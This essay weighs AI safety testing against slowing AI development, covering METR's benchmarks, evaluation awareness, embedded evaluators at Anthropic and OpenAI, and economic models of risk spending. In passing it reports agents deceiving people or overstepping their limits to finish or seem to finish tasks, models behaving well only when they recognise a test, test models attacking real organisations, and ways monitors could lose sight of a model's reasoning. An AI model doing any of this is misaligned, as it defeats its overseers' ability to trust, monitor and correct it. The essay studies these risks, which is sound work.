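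Money can solve part of this. Suppose METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work, and paid three people to attempt each one. That would take 24,000 hours and cost $2.4 million at $100 an hour, a small part of what METR has raised. The new suite could measure time horizons ten times as long as the old one could. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, models would outgrow it in a little over 13 months.

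Even with unlimited money, measuring how long a person needs for a one-month task takes a month, and someone has to design and check the task first. METR saves time by estimating some of these times instead of measuring them, which makes the results less certain. The time needed to build a good test is getting uncomfortably close to how long the test stays useful.

The new suite also includes tasks that need judgement, where models look much weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so tests of such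 work may exaggerate the models' general ability.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is already happening. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that it completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark results suggest. The length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, but staff choose which tasks to give to an AI, so these data are not a clean measure of ability either. Safety also depends on which tasks are hard for the models, because a model that is poor at choosing research directions may still be very good at breaking into computers.

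Tests for biological danger are weak for a different reason. Many are multiple-choice or short-answer questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are cheap to run and make it easy to compare companies, but a high score does not show that a model could help a beginner make a weapon in a real laboratory. More realistic tests are possible, though companies have often published too little about theirs for outsiders to interpret the results. More money and openness would help with both problems.

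### What a clean result is worth

Testers can prove that a model is dangerous with one clear example, but clean results can only put a likely limit on how often it misbehaves. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving, testers can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 in every 1,000 such tasks. For a company that runs a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 3,000 incidents a day. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need about three million clean results.

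With enough money, testers could run three million tests. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. If the model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, testers can learn only from the other 100 results. The limit then rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 30,000 incidents a day. If it recognises every test, testers can't establish a limit from clean results, however many they collect.

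Testers can make their tasks more realistic, and embedded evaluators can replace some test tasks with records of real work. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It looked at incidents the companies had reported, the incentives that training gave the models, and cheating in METR's own tasks. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped the limits set for them to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power.

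That is reassuring about the models of early 2026, though it covers only what the companies and METR had noticed. Much of METR's confidence depends on today's models having to reason in words. If a future design let a model do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, monitors would lose their best source of evidence. Researchers would then need much better ways to read a model's internal calculations. Interpretability, the field that studies this, needs new science as well as more staff.

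Testing can also be dangerous in itself, and in 2026 some models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability.

### Can AI models do the safety research?

If skilled people are scarce, AI models might do more of the work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures, meaning they made each one less frequent or less harmful but did not necessarily eliminate it. This is still a strong result, and Anthropic could run many such researchers at once if it had enough chips.

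The automated researchers started with failures that were already known. Once someone has found a failure and can measure it, a model can try one remedy after another and see which works. Finding failures that nobody has thought to look for is harder to automate, and METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests that models are still bad at it.

METR and Redwood had a related difficulty when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. With so much material to analyze, they had to leave much of the work to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in a post that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). He also raised a problem that more computing time alone would not solve, which is that researchers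 lacked good methods for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together.

Automated safety research also has to keep up with automated capability research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before. If AI doubled the speed of safety research too, researchers would get about as much done between model generations as they used to. Steps that depend on people, such as reviewing results or arguing about whether a model is safe enough, would not speed up as much. To make each new generation safer than it would otherwise have been, AI would have to help safety research more than it helps capability research, or companies would have to give safety a larger share of their chips.

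### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could also sabotage its successor while the company's staff were still the dangerous model's only users. The risk also depends partly on things that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its agents and what staff do after an alarm.

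On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access. He said the evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The team works separately from the rest of METR, whose other researchers cannot see its work even if they have their own projects with Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent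 chez Anthropic*.

The team cannot see customer data or confidential legal advice. It also has no general access to the models' architecture, or design, although Anthropic says it will usually share details when there is a strong reason. This exception may prove important because in the spring METR relied partly on information about architecture to conclude that models had to reason in words, and that monitoring was therefore likely to work. If a future Anthropic model did not have to reason in words, the evaluators would need to know.

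Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can remove information in certain narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing the removed information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

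OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. Three of the assessors have clearly described tasks:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will study | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including any that its monitors missed | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run |
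| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months, with selected models and data; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

The fourth, Transluce, can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen RL run and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October.

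### What the critics say is missing

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. An employee who becomes suspicious can usually ask a colleague in another team what happened, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least tell readers so. Mother Jones objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say over so much of the investigation.

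Anthropic's terms are better, but before they appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was the wrong group for the job. Some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. An accountant with such ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit. METR discloses the ties. It also states in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

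METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, as its November warning about the company's early-warning threshold shows, but outsiders have to take much of its work on trust. Deeper access to the companies has taught METR more, but so far it has left outsiders less able to check the findings. In the spring, when METR had less access, it could say that almost none of the information it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed so much evidence from the later study of research speed that METR acknowledges the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

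Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and to find real problems only where it has time to look. The monitoring exercise at OpenAI supports his view, since two newcomers found several serious flaws in three weeks and there are probably more. But John Strand, the security specialist, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

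METR could not easily solve this by sending more people. Six evaluators at each of four companies would require 24 of the roughly 35 employees it had earlier in the year. New groups could train their own staff, and some company researchers might leave to become evaluators, but it takes time to learn how a frontier company works and how its tests can go wrong. Barnes's difficulty in hiring suggests that a sudden increase in funding would mostly raise salaries at first.

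More evaluators would also give thieves more places to steal a company's secrets from. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and has spent more on security since. Companies can protect themselves by restricting how evaluators work, but this slows the evaluators down. For the exercise at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building.

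Gyges' most serious complaint is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot deny access to its supervisors. More money for METR would not change this, but a law that made testing mandatory could. Until such a law exists, an evaluator who finds a dangerous training run can warn the company and then the public, but only the company can stop the run.

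## Which gives more for the same effort, timing or testing?

To compare work on timing with work on testing, one has to estimate how much each lowers the chance of a catastrophe for the same money or staff time. For effort on timing, the expected fall in risk is

p × d × v

where p is the added chance that a slowdown happens, d is the number of months it gains, and v is the fall in risk per month gained. Effort on testing and safeguards lowers the risk directly, by an amount t. Timing gives more if p × d × v is larger than t.

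Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a slowdown by 0.1 percentage points, the slowdown would last 12 months, and each month would lower the risk by 0.5 points. These numbers are invented. The slowdown would lower the risk by 6 points, so the campaign's expected effect is a thousandth of that, or 0.006 points. If the risk starts at 20%, a testing project with the same budget would do equally well by removing about 1/3,300 of that risk.

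Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the input people know least about adds the most uncertainty to the answer. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the example.

| Input | Low value | High value | Expected fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a slowdown | 0.001 points | 1 point | 0.00006 to 0.06 |
| Months gained | 1.4 | 12 | 0.0007 to 0.006 |
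| Fall in risk per month | −0.06 points | 2.9 points | −0.0007 to 0.035 |

The months run from Anthropic's six-week postponement to roughly the longest delay that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could manage alone. The values for risk per month (v) come from Li Gan's 12-month pause, with no learning at the low end and Gan's usual rate of learning at the high end. The range for p is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a given campaign changes the chance of a slowdown. The size of the answer therefore depends mostly on p, while whether a slowdown does any good depends on v, the only one of the three that is negative in the table.

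The inputs also affect each other. Congress would probably pass a three-month ban more readily than a three-year one, so p falls as d rises. The twelfth month of a pause usually does less good than the first, so the formula overstates the benefit of long delays.

### Delay and safety research in one model

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) puts both kinds of effort into the takeoff model from Gan's earlier papers. At the start, half of a company's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator then moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged, so every new capability arrives on its original date. Customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

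Spent at a constant rate, that budget would raise the safety share from 5% to almost 15%. Spending more of it early does more good, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, compared with 40% for a 12-month pause. Extra safety research therefore provides 24 of the pause's 35 percentage points of risk reduction without a delay. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the research lowers it to 14% and the pause to 10%.

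The estimates for the pause and the extra safety compute both depend on Gan's assumed rate of learning, so doubts about how well safety research works are a weak reason to prefer either one. The chance of getting each matters more. On Gan's numbers, someone who could campaign for only one should choose the pause if that campaign is more than about 70% as likely to succeed as one for the compute. This comparison leaves out what customers would lose from the pause and the possibility that a rival overtakes.

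Safety research in the model also covers more than testing. Gan assumes that half of the learning from this research needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Under these assumptions, nearly tripling that share speeds up learning by about 36%. The extra chips would speed it up by less if the main shortage is skilled staff, as METR's hiring problems suggest.

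The regulator can also take the safety compute from capability research, which both delays new capabilities and increases testing. Starting from the 15% safety share, a small increase in safety compute removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research rather than from customers, because knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for the finished AI and for the chips that become available when capability research no longer needs them.

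Which source of compute takes less service from customers depends on how many of those chips they could use. Taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard for each unit of service lost if they could use all of the chips, while taking it from capability research removes about a third more if they could use none. Slowing research also becomes the better source for customers once research uses more than 64% of a company's compute. Gan reads one frontier company's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. That would favour slowing research, although the 73% must also include safety work and any free services.

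### How much is a lower risk worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. In his main case, there is a one-time 1% chance, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies do, and gives future generations no weight.

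As a rough approximation, the best share of GDP to spend each year is

s ≈ W − 1/(ξ × T)

W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In ten years, the rest of an average American's life will be worth about 120 years of income at today's value, and half of 1% of that is 0.6, so W is 0.6. ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, here 0.5, and T is the ten years available. The formula gives 40% of GDP, which is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact answer is 15.8% a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

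If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share of GDP to spend is 8.3%, and if only a fifth of a 1% risk is removable, it is 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school. That is over 4,000 times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months.

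This is a strong argument for spending more, but not for choosing testing over delay. Jones mainly compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity, which was a kind of slowdown. His guess about effectiveness is also very cautious. In his main case, the first $10 million removes about a ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk. If a year's delay removed a tenth of the removable risk, a $10 million campaign for it would reduce risk more than testing would, even with a one in 450,000 chance of success. This comparison is unfair to testing, because each of the first few million dollars probably achieves far more than the average dollar of a trillion, but it does show that we cannot use his model to choose between testing and delay.

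Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider both a society that can stop AI and one that cannot. In their main scenario, AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. If extinction could come only at the moment AI takes over, a society that can stop AI should build it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can stop it, people should be willing to pay at least 10% of their consumption every year to remove the danger, even when the risk is only about 1%. At a risk of 1%, then, the best policy is to not build the AI if that is possible, and otherwise to spend heavily on safety. The disagreement about timing and testing is largely about whether AI can be stopped.

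A tax on AI chips that funded safety research would also slow development a little. Jones suggests asking whether governments should adopt one. A levy of 1% on the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would raise more than $7 billion, about 100 times METR's commitments. It would hardly delay a cluster, since those companies have kept building even as memory prices rose by much more than 1%.

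### Who already works on each

Extra money usually does more in a field with little funding. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens estimates that efforts to get safety policies adopted receive less than a tenth as much money as safety and policy research. He also cites a count, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

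Dickens describes these figures as quick estimates, and they do not cleanly separate timing from testing, since an advocate may lobby for mandatory tests and a governance researcher may design a pause. Still, if advocacy and research are equally important and equally difficult, and the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the resources a field already has, a dollar for advocacy would do more than ten times as much as a dollar for research.

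Timing and testing may not be equally difficult. Dickens himself says that AI companies mostly use their policy budgets to oppose safety regulation, so an advocate who spends an extra dollar has to compete with them. The returns from advocacy are also uneven because they depend on votes. A campaign that leaves a bill two votes short may achieve nothing until the next Congress, while a testing team that finds only half the flaws it hoped to find has still made progress. But a campaign that supplies the last two votes can affect every frontier company in the country.

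The size of the companies also makes the comparison harder. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security, about as many people as the UK AI Security Institute had on its technical staff in 2025. A donor who pays for five more testers adds little to that total, but those testers may be among the few who are independent of the companies.

### What experts would fund

In February 2026, before a meeting on existential risks, organisers asked AI safety leaders which work deserved significantly more resources. According to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 58 people each chose up to three of 14 fields. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

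These answers favour institutional work over technical work, but the organisers did not list slowing AI as a separate option. One respondent complained about this and would have given a slowdown or pause "much more". Someone who voted for policy may have wanted better testing laws rather than a slowdown. The organisers also asked where to add resources, so technical research may rank low only because it already has more than the other options.

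The sample is also narrow. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and people who put it near zero rarely attend such meetings. One commenter thought that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and had read each other's influential essays beforehand. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays.

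Another survey asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research. According to *Expert Survey*, some of the most promising were tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, deception, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with better oversight of AI agents. The researchers did not ask about slowing development, so someone could agree with both groups by wanting more policy work overall and more testing within the technical budget. Neither survey asked experts to choose between a month of delay and another team of testers.

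### Testing first or timing first

The practical argument for testing is that people can do it now. A team needs a company's permission, but not a majority in Congress or a treaty with China, and the flaws it finds are worth fixing however fast development goes. If every attempt to slow development fails, testing will provide most of the protection available. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development, but he disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign instead. He thinks it is especially valuable to make sure that AI models doing alignment research are safe.

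Dickens would put policy advocacy first. He says researchers understand alignment well enough to know they are nowhere close to solving it, whereas nobody knows how hard it would be to get good laws passed. He also thinks research suits long timelines, because a field may need 10 to 20 years to reach a consensus. METR has had difficulty building tests faster than models outgrow them, which supports the worry that research is too slow for short timelines. But if an enforceable rule takes four to six years, as a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan estimated, a short timeline weakens the case for advocacy as well as research.

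Dickens cites SB 1047 as evidence that laws are achievable. This California AI safety bill passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. He also expected Congress to become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections, which now seems likely. But President Trump could veto a federal limit too, which makes SB 1047's near success weaker evidence that one could become law.

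Grace thinks people judge the two kinds of work unfairly. In her 2022 essay, she imagines people who spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, find it too hard, and then dismiss slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating many people. She writes that "one shouldn't apply such different standards of ambition" to the two kinds of work. She thinks the first guess on whether to slow AI should be "probably" and that the idea deserves much more thought before anyone rejects it.

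Her idea of slowing AI is also much broader than a treaty or a ban. Researchers could decline to work on capabilities, investors could move money to less dangerous projects, and journals could confirm that a result is correct without publishing the details. Physicists did something similar in the 1940s to avoid helping Germany's nuclear research. Some of these steps would need only a few people, so they could be far more likely to succeed than a law, although each would probably gain much less time.

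Grace is right that difficulty alone is a poor reason to dismiss a slowdown, but a better reason is that partial success can do harm. In early online debates about a pause, one sceptic argued that a slowdown that ended too soon, left out some countries or held back only the most careful companies would probably make things worse. The sceptic accepted that slowing AI might be good if it took no effort, but said campaigners had to consider what else they could do with their time. A supporter replied that a moderate success would reveal a strategy that people could expand. The sceptic was more interested in early steps towards lasting rules, such as monitoring compute and testing models during training.

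The chance of some slowdown is clearly higher now, after this year's postponed training runs and the employees' statement on pacing. But the sceptic's worry about partial success still applies, because a pause that binds only the leader helps the companies behind it. Technical research can backfire too, if a safety method also makes models more capable, but a failed alignment experiment rarely gives a rival the lead.

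Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens believes that people who stressed how important AI would be encouraged others to build it, and he wants campaigners to stress the danger instead. He found that peaceful protests increased public support. In a brief review of past regulation, he also found that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not, though there were counterexamples. He spent only three months on the whole report and has no background in policy, so these findings are only a reason to doubt that campaigns usually backfire.

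### How each changes the value of the other

A test can show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one new model in five is dangerous and that companies pause for six months after every model. If they paused only after a failed test, and the test caught 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, they would pause after 24% of models. The average delay would fall from six months to about 1.4, and the pauses would still cover four-fifths of the dangerous models. In the formula, each month of delay would lower the risk more than three times as much as it would if companies paused after every model.

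A failed safety test would probably also make a slowdown easier to win, since it gives a regulator a stronger case than a forecast alone. The delay in turn helps testers, because a team with two extra months can build harder tasks, check whether the company's repairs work, and look for dangers nobody listed in advance.

Good results can have the opposite effect. In the example, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%, which is a fair reason to let development continue. If models recognise most tests and the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance only to 18%. The company could announce the same pass in both cases. Testing can therefore weaken support for a useful delay unless evaluators also publish how often their tests miss a problem.

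A limit on pace also requires measurements that rival companies accept, and testers would have to make them. Grace's definition of slowing includes rules that require a company to prove safety before it goes further. By that definition, Congress would be acting on both timing and testing if it required companies to pass a safety test before training further.

Timing and testing compete most for people. Attendees at the February meeting broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding AI safety back. An inspector who checks compliance with a pacing law needs many of the same skills as an embedded evaluator. If a government hired 30 such inspectors next year, it might take most of them from the groups that now test models. A lawyer who can draft a bill could not easily do their work, so for many people the choice depends less on the formula than on their skills.

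Work on timing competes less with testing for money when testing groups have more funds than they can spend on staff. A donor could then pay for advocacy or for training new evaluators without taking much from today's tests.

Political attention is harder to split between testing and timing. A Congress that has just passed a testing law may feel that it has dealt with AI and put off limiting the pace of development for another year. But it may also find a limit easier to write once testers are in place. Supporters of a slowdown could reduce the risk of delay by writing the testing law so that a failed test stops a training run without another vote.
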